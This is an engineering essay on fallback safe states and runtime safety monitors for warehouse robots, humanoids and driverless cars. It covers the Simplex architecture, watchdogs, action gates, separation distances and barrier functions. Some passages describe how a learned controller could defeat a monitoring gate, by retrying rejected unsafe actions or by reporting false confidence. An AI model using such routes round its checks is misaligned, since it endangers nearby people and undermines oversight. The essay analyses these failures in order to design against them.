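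The fifth generation, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. It monitors its surroundings for people and avoids them, stops or sits down, depending on what sort of human presence it detects, according to a company statement quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Sitting makes sense as a safe state because a seated robot has less far to fall and doesn't need to balance on its feet.

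It is unclear whether the robot can sit down in time. If sitting takes two seconds and someone approaches at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the safeguarding standard ISO 13855, that person covers 3.2 metres while the robot sits. The robot has to start sitting when the person is 4.8 metres away to finish before they come within its falling range of 1.6 metres, and it has to detect them even earlier. It may not have that much warning at a blind corner between two shelves. Agility's account gives no sitting times or rates of falling, so a buyer would have to ask for both. Claims Journal still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels.

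### When moving away does harm

A driverless car can do serious harm by pulling over, even though that seems clearly better than stopping in traffic. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's driverless permits that month.

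Cruise told the US road safety regulator in a November 2023 recall report that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and that its response to this kind of crash was to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after certain collisions. An engineering analysis that accompanied the law firm Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report on the crash found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera until the car's final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

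Pulling over was a sensible safe state for the crash the software had registered. The mistake was to let the choice of safe state depend on a classification that could be wrong, when an error would make pulling over much worse than staying put. Suppose that dragging someone is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in a thousand, which the software can rarely establish right after a collision.

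This is a reason for a robot to stay put after any contact it can't explain. Likewise, if the warehouse robot's base bumps into something at floor level, it should stop rather than drive to a parking spot, even if its scanner shows nothing ahead. Staying put is also risky, because another car may run into the stopped one. But other drivers and rescuers have a chance to react to a blocked lane, while the woman under the Cruise car had no chance to react.

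### How long a hold can last

A stopped robot still uses energy if its motors, sensors and computers stay on. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of robotaxis belonging to Waymo, the largest US operator, got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio. Some lost power and some needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) attributes the stoppages to empty batteries and reports that clearing the cars took several hours.

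The evidence about the batteries is second-hand. Trock relies on news reports and social media posts, and Waymo blamed extreme congestion in its statement to ABC7 without mentioning batteries. The cars were also waiting in a traffic jam, not in a safe state entered after a failure. But a car that stayed in a safe state for a long time would face the same battery limit.

The time limit of a hold depends on the charge left when it begins. If a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 4 kilowatts, three hours in a jam use 12 kilowatt-hours, about 13% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery, the size in the Jaguar I-Pace that Waymo has used for years. A well-charged car would have plenty left, but one that was already heading back to charge could run out. A designer therefore has to calculate the limit for the lowest charge at which the robot will ever operate.

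A stopped car with power can move aside for a fire engine when the road clears or when a remote operator helps it. If it runs out of power, it needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. In the ABC7 report, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, says that a company with a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 stuck cars at once.

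Heat can impose a shorter time limit on an arm. A motor that holds up a heavy box with the arm fully extended produces torque continuously, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of that torque. The drive eventually shuts down to protect the motor, leaving only the brakes to hold the arm. If bending the elbow halves the box's distance from the shoulder, it halves the torque at the shoulder and cuts the heat there to roughly a quarter, ignoring the weight of the arm itself.

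### Does a stop in a live lane count?

The safe state of a driverless vehicle is called the minimal risk condition, and experts disagree about what qualifies. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 4 car has to reach this condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. The level a company may claim can therefore depend on whether a stop in the middle of the road qualifies.

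The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the standard should set a minimum that any such stop has to meet. Smith would classify a car waiting for remote assistance as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but level 3 is arguably the better description if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. Smith had already made this argument, and repeated it after Waymo cars stopped in intersections during a San Francisco blackout, some of them blocking one another.

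The standard's notes support the looser reading, since they allow a vehicle to stop within its current path of travel as well as to leave the lane. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also lets a car slow down and stop in its lane with its hazard lights on if the driver doesn't respond. These allowances make sense because a car with broken steering can't reach the shoulder, and one that has lost its sensors may be more dangerous moving than stopped. A strict rule against stopping in a lane could lead a car to attempt the same kind of manoeuvre as Cruise's car did.

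Most of the disagreement is about whether "minimal" means the lowest risk that the car can still achieve or a risk low enough for other road users. Under the first reading, almost any stop qualifies once enough has gone wrong, even if the manufacturer should have prevented the failure. The second reading rules out some stops even when the car had no safer option. Smith also reports, with regret, that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition". The new name would fit the first reading better, because a mitigated risk can still be high.

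Smith's comparison with a human driver seems the most useful way to judge when a car can be excused for stopping in its lane. A person whose steering failed would also stop there, so a car with the same fault can be excused. But most people would treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and drive on, so a car that stops because it can't interpret the light can't be excused on the same grounds. The comparison is harder to apply when the failure has no human equivalent, such as a lost data link. The fair question then is probably whether a competent designer could have given the car a better option.

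The danger of a stopped car depends more on the speed of the road than on what the stop is called. A driver who comes upon a stopped car at 65 mph needs over 100 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². At 25 mph the distance is about 26 metres. A stop that is only annoying on a city street may therefore kill someone on a freeway. Anyone judging a driverless system should ask where it is allowed to stop, for how long, and what it does after that.

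### Putting several safe states in order

Because any single state can be unavailable or wrong, a robot needs several, with a rule for moving between them. The first should be the one that leaves people safest when everything except the policy works. The last should need as little as possible. For the warehouse robot, the order might be:

| Safe state | What has to work | When to leave it |
|---|---|---|
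| Box on the floor or a shelf, robot parked clear of the aisle | Power, motors, joint sensors, brakes, scanner, map | The scanner fails, or parking takes longer than 30 seconds |
| Hold position, with the load lowered if the space below is clear | Power, motors, joint sensors, brakes | A joint drifts, a motor overheats, or the battery reaches its reserve |
| Category 1 stop: controlled braking, then power off | Power and motors for about a second, brakes | The robot isn't slowing as it should |
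| Category 0 stop: power off at once | Brakes | A person takes over |

Each state in this table needs only parts that the state above it also needs, so a single failure can't remove a simpler state while leaving a more demanding one available. If the scanner fails on the way to the parking spot, the robot can still hold position, and if a joint sensor then fails, it can still cut the power. Putting a compliant hold near the bottom of the list would break this rule, because it needs force estimates that holding position doesn't. It works better as a side branch that the robot enters from holding position after contact with a person, and leaves by closing the brakes once the arm is clear of the person.

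The designer also has to check the transitions between states. An arm may be safe in hold position and safe with the power off, yet drop a box when switching between them. The robot should therefore leave each state early enough to reach the next one under control. Suppose it draws 150 watts in hold position and keeps 50 watt-hours in reserve for lowering the arm and signalling for help. If it has 200 watt-hours left when it stops, it can hold for (200 − 50) / 150, or one hour. It should then lower its load and cut the power, even if no one has arrived.

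PX4, an open-source flight controller, can send a drone home when the battery reaches one threshold and land it on the spot at a lower one. The higher threshold has to leave enough energy for the trip home, which takes more energy the further away the drone is and can take much more against the wind.

The robot should be able to move down its list of fallback states on its own, but not back up. If a scanner fails and recovers every few seconds, a robot that climbs back up each time will keep starting and stopping, and people nearby can't predict what it will do next. The list also has to work for a whole fleet. If thirty robots lose their network at once, they will all look for a parking space. If there are only ten spaces, the other twenty robots need somewhere to stop that doesn't block the first ten or the exit.

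A humanoid has fewer fallbacks. It can step away, stand still or sit, but all of these need power, joint sensors and working legs. If none of them is possible, it falls. The designer can make a fall less likely with a second battery or duplicate sensors, and less harmful with padding or a controller that folds the legs on the way down. If the remaining risk is still too high, the barriers have to stay in place to keep people out of falling range.

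## Separating the fallback from the learned software

A robot can't reach any of these safe states if the fault that disables its learned software also disables the fallback controller. The Simplex architecture keeps the fallback controller separate from the learned software. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, originally as a way to upgrade the software of a running factory.

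*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers could raise the yield with a minor change to the control program. The line manager refused to install it because the previous change had shut the line down. Running three copies of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one copy, the other two outvote it. If they upgrade two and the upgrade has a bug, the two faulty copies outvote the old one.

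### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and switching logic that decides which of them commands the machine. The unverified controller is normally in command. The simple one takes over before the machine leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring it to the safe state without harm. In an early demonstration, Sha and colleagues let the audience rewrite a program that balanced a pendulum upright and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

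Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but unproven. The system starts a timer and runs the fast program first, letting it rearrange the list but not add or delete items. If the program finishes in time, the system checks the order with a quick pass through the list. If the program is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

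A robot is harder to check, because nobody can tell from a motor command whether it is the right one for fetching a blue box. Sha's solution is to allow any command, right or wrong, that would leave the robot in the recoverable region. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which is normally flown by a complex controller that should stay within the limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

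Developers therefore have to trust the simple controller, the switching logic, the sensors that feed them and the hardware they run on. Sha requires these parts to be safe from corruption by faults in the unverified software, to always run on time, and to survive the hardware faults the designers planned for. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, lists typical choices for the trusted side: a classical controller, a basic operating system and well-established hardware with duplicate parts. The slides put neural networks on the unverified side.

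The learned policy needs no such proof, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its internals. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the argument gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it each time they change that controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

### A layout for the warehouse robot

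Nuclear plants follow a strict form of this separation. Canadian regulations require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A battery-powered robot has less room, but the warehouse robot could divide its parts like this:

| | Learned side | Fallback side |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Main computer with a graphics chip | Small motion computer, plus a safety PLC |
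| Software | Policy and planning | Joint controllers, fallback controller, switching logic, watchdog |
| Power | Main battery | Main battery, with a small reserve battery |
| Sensors | Cameras, microphone | Laser scanner, bumpers, two position sensors on each joint and wheel |
| Network | Warehouse Wi-Fi | Cables inside the robot |

Suppose the policy outputs a chunk of 20 motions. The main computer sends them to the motion computer, one every 50 milliseconds. The switch sits just before the joint controllers and passes them either the policy's target or the fallback controller's. The joint controllers then send torque commands to the drives over the motor bus, the cable that connects the drives to the motion computer.

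The safety PLC has its own wires to the drives, and a drive can produce torque only while the PLC keeps a voltage on its wire. When the scanner detects someone too close, the PLC makes the motion computer switch to the fallback controller, which brakes. If the wheels are still turning half a second later, the PLC removes the voltage, which cuts the torque and closes the brakes. A broken wire has the same effect. The most basic stop needs only the scanner, the PLC, the drives and the brakes, while lowering a box or parking also needs the motion computer. On a humanoid, cutting the torque causes a fall, so the computer that balances it has to be as reliable as the PLC.

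The fallback side must have final control of the motors, so the main computer has no connection to the motor bus. If both computers could write to the bus, the policy's next target might override a braking command 50 milliseconds later. In the Tempe case, the companies switched off Volvo's braking partly because the brake module couldn't rank conflicting commands. Sha and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1995. In their design, the unverified program can communicate with the outside only through the safety unit, because otherwise the safety unit couldn't confine it to safe operation.

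Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a similar layout on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. The safe side and the learned side share one chip, but a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, gives each its own processor cores, memory and ports. The safe side has the laser scanner and the motors, and the learned side has the camera and the internet connection. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe side triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

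The team then simulated an attack by doubling the speeds that the neural network commanded. The safe side capped the speed whenever the rover got too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course without hitting anything. This is good evidence that the safe side can contain bad commands, but weaker evidence about security, because the simulated attacker changed only the commanded speed and didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

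### The watchdog

The fallback side also has to take over when the learned side crashes or freezes. A watchdog does this by requiring a regular signal and treating silence as a reason to stop. On the warehouse robot it could work as follows:

1. The PLC adds one to a counter every 10 milliseconds and sends the counter to the main computer.
2. When the camera takes an image, the main computer attaches the current count. This image count stays with every motion that the policy computes from the image.
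3. Every 50 milliseconds, the main computer sends a message with the next motion, its image count, the latest count it has received and a checksum, a number that reveals whether the message has changed on the way.
4. The PLC accepts the message if the checksum is right, the motion is within the joints' limits, the latest count is at most 100 milliseconds old and the image count at most 1.5 seconds old.
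5. Each accepted message restarts a 100-millisecond timer. If the timer runs out, the fallback controller takes over.

If the main computer fails just after sending a message, the base rolls another 10 cm before the timer runs out, then 15 cm while braking. A shorter timer would reduce the stopping distance by a few centimetres but cause more needless stops. Nesti and colleagues also built a pendulum that allows its neural network 4 milliseconds per cycle, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds. With so little margin, a working system could easily miss a deadline eventually.

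A repeated message must not count as fresh, because it can keep arriving after its sender has failed. Many programs exchange data through a buffer that keeps the last message until a new one replaces it. If the policy crashes while its last command is "drive forward at 1.0 m/s", the motion computer could keep reading that command forever. Numbering the messages exposes exact repeats but not a backlog, such as a queue of messages that arrives in order but two seconds late after a network jam. The PLC's counter detects both problems because the PLC measures each message's age by its own clock.

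Developers sometimes have a small separate program send the signal, and that program may keep running after the policy has frozen. The image count guards against this. When a healthy chunk's last motion is due, the image behind it is about 1.3 seconds old, so the 1.5-second limit leaves a little slack and still exposes a frozen policy. The camera itself should number its images, because otherwise a frozen camera could keep supplying the same picture as if it were new.

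A watchdog doesn't check whether a motion is sensible. A policy may send fresh messages while steering the gripper into someone's arm, so the robot still needs the scanner and its other monitors. The robot also shouldn't always cut power when messages stop, as Agility found when a lost link made Digit fall over.

### What the learned stack may do to the stop path

The learned software may request a stop at any time, but it must not be able to disable, delay or reconfigure one. An unnecessary stop wastes some working time, whereas a robot that keeps moving when it should stop can injure someone.

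Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. In their setup, a gate admits or rejects each action that a learned controller proposes. Their upper limit on the chance of a safety violation holds for any learned controller, even a malicious one, as long as the controller has no other route to the motors, the fallback is sound, and the gate keeps every unsafe action out of the permitted set with a known reliability. Waiving the check when the controller reports high confidence voids the guarantee, because a bad controller can report high confidence every time.

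Allowing the policy to try again after a rejection can also weaken the gate. Suppose the gate admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions until the gate admits one. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through within n proposals is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. Wan and colleagues recommend computing the whole set of safe actions in advance with a fixed calculation, so that the only uncertainty left is about the robot's state. A simpler precaution is to trigger the fallback after two or three rejections in a row.

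The rule gets inconvenient when the robot has to pass through an aisle narrower than the scanner's protective zone, because the shelves trigger a stop. A developer might then let the policy shrink the zone, which would break the rule. In a safer design, the PLC chooses the zone from the wheel speed it measures itself and allows a small zone only at very low speed. The policy can then get through the aisle by slowing down. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe would also have broken the rule, since it let the driving software hold back its own emergency braking.

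Software updates need the same boundary. The maker can send a new policy over Wi-Fi to the main computer, but the network should have no route to the PLC's program, the scanner zones or the watchdog's time limits. Changing those should require someone to plug in a cable and use a key, then test the stop again. Otherwise anyone who breaks into the update server could switch off the protection on every robot in the fleet.

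A new policy can make a robot more dangerous even if the gate and the fallback stay the same, because a real fallback has a small chance of failing each time it acts. Wan and colleagues conclude that such a policy needs no new safety argument, which is right for their worst-case limit but too generous for a real robot. In the earlier example, a policy that needed rescuing every hundred hours led to one dangerous failure per million hours. An update that needs rescuing every hour would lead to a hundred such failures in the same time. The maker should therefore count rescues after each update and withdraw any update that needs too many.

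### Shared parts that defeat the separation

Two computers don't give much protection if both depend on the same failing part. *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the example of an oven with two computers and one temperature sensor. If the sensor fails, both computers are wrong, and they agree with each other. A robot has many more parts that its two sides might share:

| Shared part | How one fault affects both sides | Remedy |
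|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides a person from the policy and the fallback | Give the fallback a laser scanner |
| Clock | The main computer's clock freezes, so the watchdog's timer never runs out | Give the watchdog its own clock |
| Battery | A dip in voltage restarts both computers in mid-motion | Add a reserve battery, and brakes that close without power |
| Map | The edge of a loading dock is in the wrong place, for driving and for parking | Use a safe state that needs no map, and add a sensor for floor edges |
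| Chip | Overheating shuts down both virtual machines | Put the watchdog on a separate chip |

Using a single chip saves space and power but leaves the rover exposed to the fault in the last row. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* instead puts the fallback in dedicated hardware. In tests on a pendulum, that design kept working despite deliberate faults in the controller software and the operating system.

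Shared information is harder to notice than a shared part. The warehouse robot's fallback controller should lower its box only if nobody is underneath. The easiest way to check is to use the learned stack's existing estimate of where people are, but the fallback may be running because that estimate is wrong. A distance sensor under the gripper could confirm that the space below is clear. Without one, the robot should keep holding the box.

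A designer may want the fallback to use the learned estimate because the fallback's own sensors can't distinguish between two situations. The shin-height scanner gives the same reading whether or not someone's head is in the path of the arm. Wan and colleagues prove that no rule based on those readings can solve this. If the readings are identical, a monitor that permits the motion 99% of the time when no head is there will also permit it 99% of the time when one is. The learned software can still help, as long as its information only makes the robot more cautious. The robot stops if the learned software detects a head, and the fallback's own limits still apply if it doesn't.

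An external safety controller that works by radio adds another shared weakness, since interference can cut off every robot in the building at once. A radio link is fine as an extra way to request a stop, but the robot still needs to carry everything required to reach its safe state when the link fails.

### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer with a separate, checkable obstacle detector to a simulated driverless car. A neural network still detects and classifies objects. The safety layer uses a conventional algorithm that detects obstacles without classifying them. It works through the points measured by a laser scanner, from the ground upward, and registers an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than ten degrees. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit before it could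 stop, the safety layer brakes.

The algorithm is simple enough for the team to calculate how tall an obstacle must be to guarantee its detection at a given distance. From that they derive a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking deceleration, L the longest computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and about 21 metres to stop, the limit is 17.7 m/s, or 40 mph.

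The figure of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. By the team's own timings, detection and fault handling together can take up to 0.048 seconds, and a scanner that turns ten times a second could add another 0.1 seconds. Those delays would lower the speed limit to about 16.7 m/s, so the error is small in this case.

The team tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars of 16 clear-weather scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in several pieces, which left no missed obstacles. If the 7,565 were independent, the 3/T rule would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500. But many are probably the same vehicle in successive frames, which makes the evidence weaker. Fog would also make a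 large difference, since it can cut a laser scanner's range a hundredfold.

In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached another vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, the team removed the other vehicle from the neural network's output. Below the speed limit, the safety layer then did as well as a car that braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions than that car, as the formula predicts.

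The guarantee has two large gaps. It covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. The safety layer also releases the brakes once the neural network detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting a deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and a layer that can only brake can't make that choice. But it lets the learned software cancel a stop. The design would probably have done little in the Tempe crash, which helped motivate it, because Uber's software had detected an object where the woman was but misjudged its path. The warehouse robot's scanner should stop the base whether or not the policy has detected the person.

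*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) splits the policy itself into two parts. A large network condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short summary. A separate module chooses the motion from that summary and simple measurements, such as distances and the robot's position. This split could make it more feasible to prove properties of the second module, but the robot would still need a watchdog and an independent stop in case the computer fails.

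### Switching or filtering

When a command is unsafe, the fallback side can take over completely, as in Simplex, or change the command just enough to make it safe. A safety filter does the latter by checking every command and passing on the nearest safe one. If the policy drives toward a person at 1.0 m/s, a full takeover stops the robot, whereas a filter might slow it to 0.4 m/s and steer it slightly to the left.

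Switching is easier to trust because the fallback controller has one job, engineers can test it separately, and it is always clear which controller is in charge. The drawback is that the robot abandons its task, sometimes when a small correction would have been enough. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the policy's freedom also depends on the size of the recoverable region that engineers can certify. If that region is small, the fallback takes over too often. Their design enlarges the region by switching between several fallback controllers.

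Filtering lets the robot keep working, which matters in a warehouse where people pass every minute. But a filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem for every command, and it needs a good model of the robot. Jäger and colleagues note that it can also introduce chattering, a rapid back and forth between corrections. Something still has to stop the robot if the calculation fails.

A filter can also make an action chunk unsafe by slowing only part of it. Suppose a chunk drives the base forward one metre and then extends the arm. If the filter halves the speed of the wheels alone, the arm extends when the base has gone only half a metre, and may hit a shelf upright. The filter should slow the whole chunk so that the arm and wheels stay in step. The robot then executes the motions later, so the watchdog may reject the last ones as too old.

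*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, proposes a variant of Simplex for robots whose fallback controller is too complex to verify. At each step, the unverified fallback generates a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a safe state. If a trusted checker finds the sequence safe, it stores the sequence and the main controller stays in control. Otherwise, the robot follows the last sequence that passed. In simulations, this kept 12 robots and 15 F-16 aircraft from colliding as they crossed a circle. The method might suit a humanoid whose fallback is to sit down, which is hard to verify for every posture, but the checker would have to predict the robot's balance accurately many times a second.

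The warehouse robot can combine filtering with switching, as the rover does by capping its speed at two distances from an obstacle and stopping at a third. Each command should go from the policy to the filter, then to the switch, and then to the joint controllers. In this order, the filter can be fairly complicated because people's safety doesn't depend on it. If it miscalculates, the scanner can still trigger a stop, and if it takes too long, the watchdog's timer runs out.

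## Deciding when to take over from the robot's physical state

The warehouse robot's scanner must trigger a stop early enough that the robot halts before it reaches anyone. It shouldn't trigger much earlier than that, because people walk past all day and every needless stop interrupts the robot's work. The right moment depends on speeds, delays and distances, which engineers can measure, not on the policy's goal.

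### The protective separation distance

Industrial robots that work near people often use speed and separation monitoring, which means that the robot slows down or stops before anyone gets closer than a calculated distance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give this protective separation distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes much of that specification. Part 1 of the new edition excludes applications on mobile platforms, so it doesn't cover the warehouse robot, but the physics behind the formula is the same.

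S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. S_r is the distance the robot covers during its reaction time, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, can reach into the detection zone before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

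Suppose someone walks toward the warehouse robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds, and the designer allows a total of 0.2 m for reach and measurement error. The third column of this table assumes the stop can interrupt an action chunk. The last column assumes the stop has to wait for a one-second chunk to finish.

| Term | What it covers | Stop interrupts the chunk | Stop waits for the chunk |
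|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's walk | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.10 m |
| S_s | Braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Reach and measurement error | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m | 3.69 m |

A robot that needs 3.69 m of clear space can hardly work in a warehouse aisle, so a stop must be able to interrupt an action chunk. Better brakes wouldn't help much, because braking accounts for only 15 cm of that distance. Each second of delay adds 2.6 m, because the robot and the person are both moving.

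The reaction time in the formula has to be the longest that can occur. Bricher and Müller measured theirs by flashing a light bulb in view of a camera and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to do most of its processing twice. They tested each algorithm for five minutes, which gives a fair estimate but could easily miss a rare slow cycle. For the warehouse robot, every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm, and a scanner that turns ten times a second can add that much delay by itself.

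The person's speed is an assumption too. When a system can't measure it, Bricher and Müller use 1.6 m/s for distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below that, where a reaching arm matters more than walking. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. That gives a separation distance of about 0.35 m, which would rise to about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s with its other values unchanged. A separation distance therefore means little unless the maker also states the assumed speed. None of these speeds covers someone running; at 3 m/s, the warehouse robot would need 1.65 m.

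The 0.2 m allowance is probably too small as well. The scanner sits at shin height, and a person who leans forward can put a hand much further than 20 cm ahead of their shins.

Slowing down is often better than stopping. At 0.5 m/s the warehouse robot needs only 0.69 m, so it can keep working near people if it slows as they approach. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that gives the highest permitted speed for each distance. With the paper's settings, an arm may move toward an approaching person at about 1.4 m/s from 2 m away and 0.57 m/s from 1 m, but it must be almost stationary at 0.5 m.

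A humanoid is harder to fit into the formula because its stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride, and because it may be walking toward the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore bases its distance on the slowest stop the team measured and describes the result as a worst-case bound, not a certified value. The team also limits the robot's speed and where it may walk. A buyer should ask how many stops such a bound is based on, and in which postures.

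### The recoverable region

Maintaining the separation distance is one way to keep a robot inside its recoverable region, where the fallback controller can still bring it to the safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it has left the recoverable region. A parked car two feet from the same wall is well inside the region.

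The region therefore depends on speed as well as position, and also on the fallback. Stronger brakes or a quicker reaction make it larger.

Before passing on a command, the switching logic computes which states the robot could be in at the next check. The command goes through only if all of those states are in the recoverable region. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.

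Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight at a shelf at speed v. With a reaction time T_r and a braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of

v × T_r + v² / (2a)

At 1.0 m/s, the robot covers 0.10 m while reacting and 0.15 m while braking, or 0.25 m in total. Suppose the switching logic checks every 0.1 seconds and the robot is 0.40 m from the shelf. One more step would take it to 0.30 m, which still leaves enough room to stop, so the logic allows that step. The next would take it to 0.20 m, which is too close, so the fallback takes over at 0.30 m and the robot stops 0.05 m short of the shelf.

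If the logic checked only every 0.3 seconds, it would have had to block the first step too, because the robot would have been 0.10 m from the shelf by the next check. Less frequent checks mean the logic must intervene earlier. Speed has an even larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 2.0 m/s the robot would need 0.80 m to stop, more than three times as much.

A real robot also has an arm, a load and people moving around it, so its recoverable region is too complex for a one-line formula. Engineers have three main ways to compute the rule for when to take over.

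### Computing every state the robot could reach

Reachability analysis computes every state the robot could reach within a set time, whatever the policy commands. If any of these states is unsafe, the fallback takes over.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses this method in a programming framework for drones and other robots. The switching logic runs at a fixed interval and hands over to the fallback if any sequence of commands could cause a collision within two intervals. It has to look two intervals ahead because the next check is one interval away and the fallback may need up to one more interval to issue a command.

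The same rule can cover the battery. SOTER calculates the most charge the drone could use in two intervals and subtracts it from the current charge. If what remains might not be enough to land from the drone's greatest height, the fallback lands the drone.

The guarantee is strong because it covers every command, including malicious ones. It holds only if the engineers know the limits of the robot's motion, the estimate of its position is accurate within known bounds, and the fallback runs on time. Because the calculation allows for commands that no sensible policy would give, such as full acceleration into a wall, the fallback takes over more often than necessary. Desai and colleagues point out that engineers could narrow the range of commands, but the guarantee would then depend on the policy staying within that range.

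The other difficulty is computing time. Suppose an engineer divides each variable into 100 values and works out in advance which combinations are recoverable. A robot moving along a line has two variables, position and speed, which gives 10,000 combinations. A base that can also turn and move sideways has six, which gives a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14, which gives 10²⁸. For arms, engineers therefore have to simplify the problem or calculate only the part that matters at each moment. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a recoverable region computed in advance can be much smaller than the true one.

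### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function is a formula h that measures how much safety margin the robot has left. It is positive inside the chosen safe region and zero at its edge. A safety filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In plain words, the margin may shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left. At the edge it may not shrink at all.

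For example, if h is the distance to the shelf and α is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm. It slows down smoothly instead of stopping suddenly, as it would if a braking controller took over at the last moment.

If α is 10, the filter allows 1.0 m/s until the robot is 10 cm from the shelf, but the robot needs 15 cm to brake. It hits the shelf because it can't carry out a command that satisfies the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require proof that, in every state of the region, the robot can carry out some command that does. For the warehouse robot, a better h would be the distance to the shelf minus the distance needed to stop. The main challenge of the method is finding a suitable function for a complicated robot, with a region large enough to work in.

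Parma and colleagues built a barrier function for a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots. Their h is the smallest predicted distance between the arm and a person during an emergency stop, minus a 25 cm allowance. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration as well as speed, and the controller updates it 500 times a second. If no command satisfies the inequality, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

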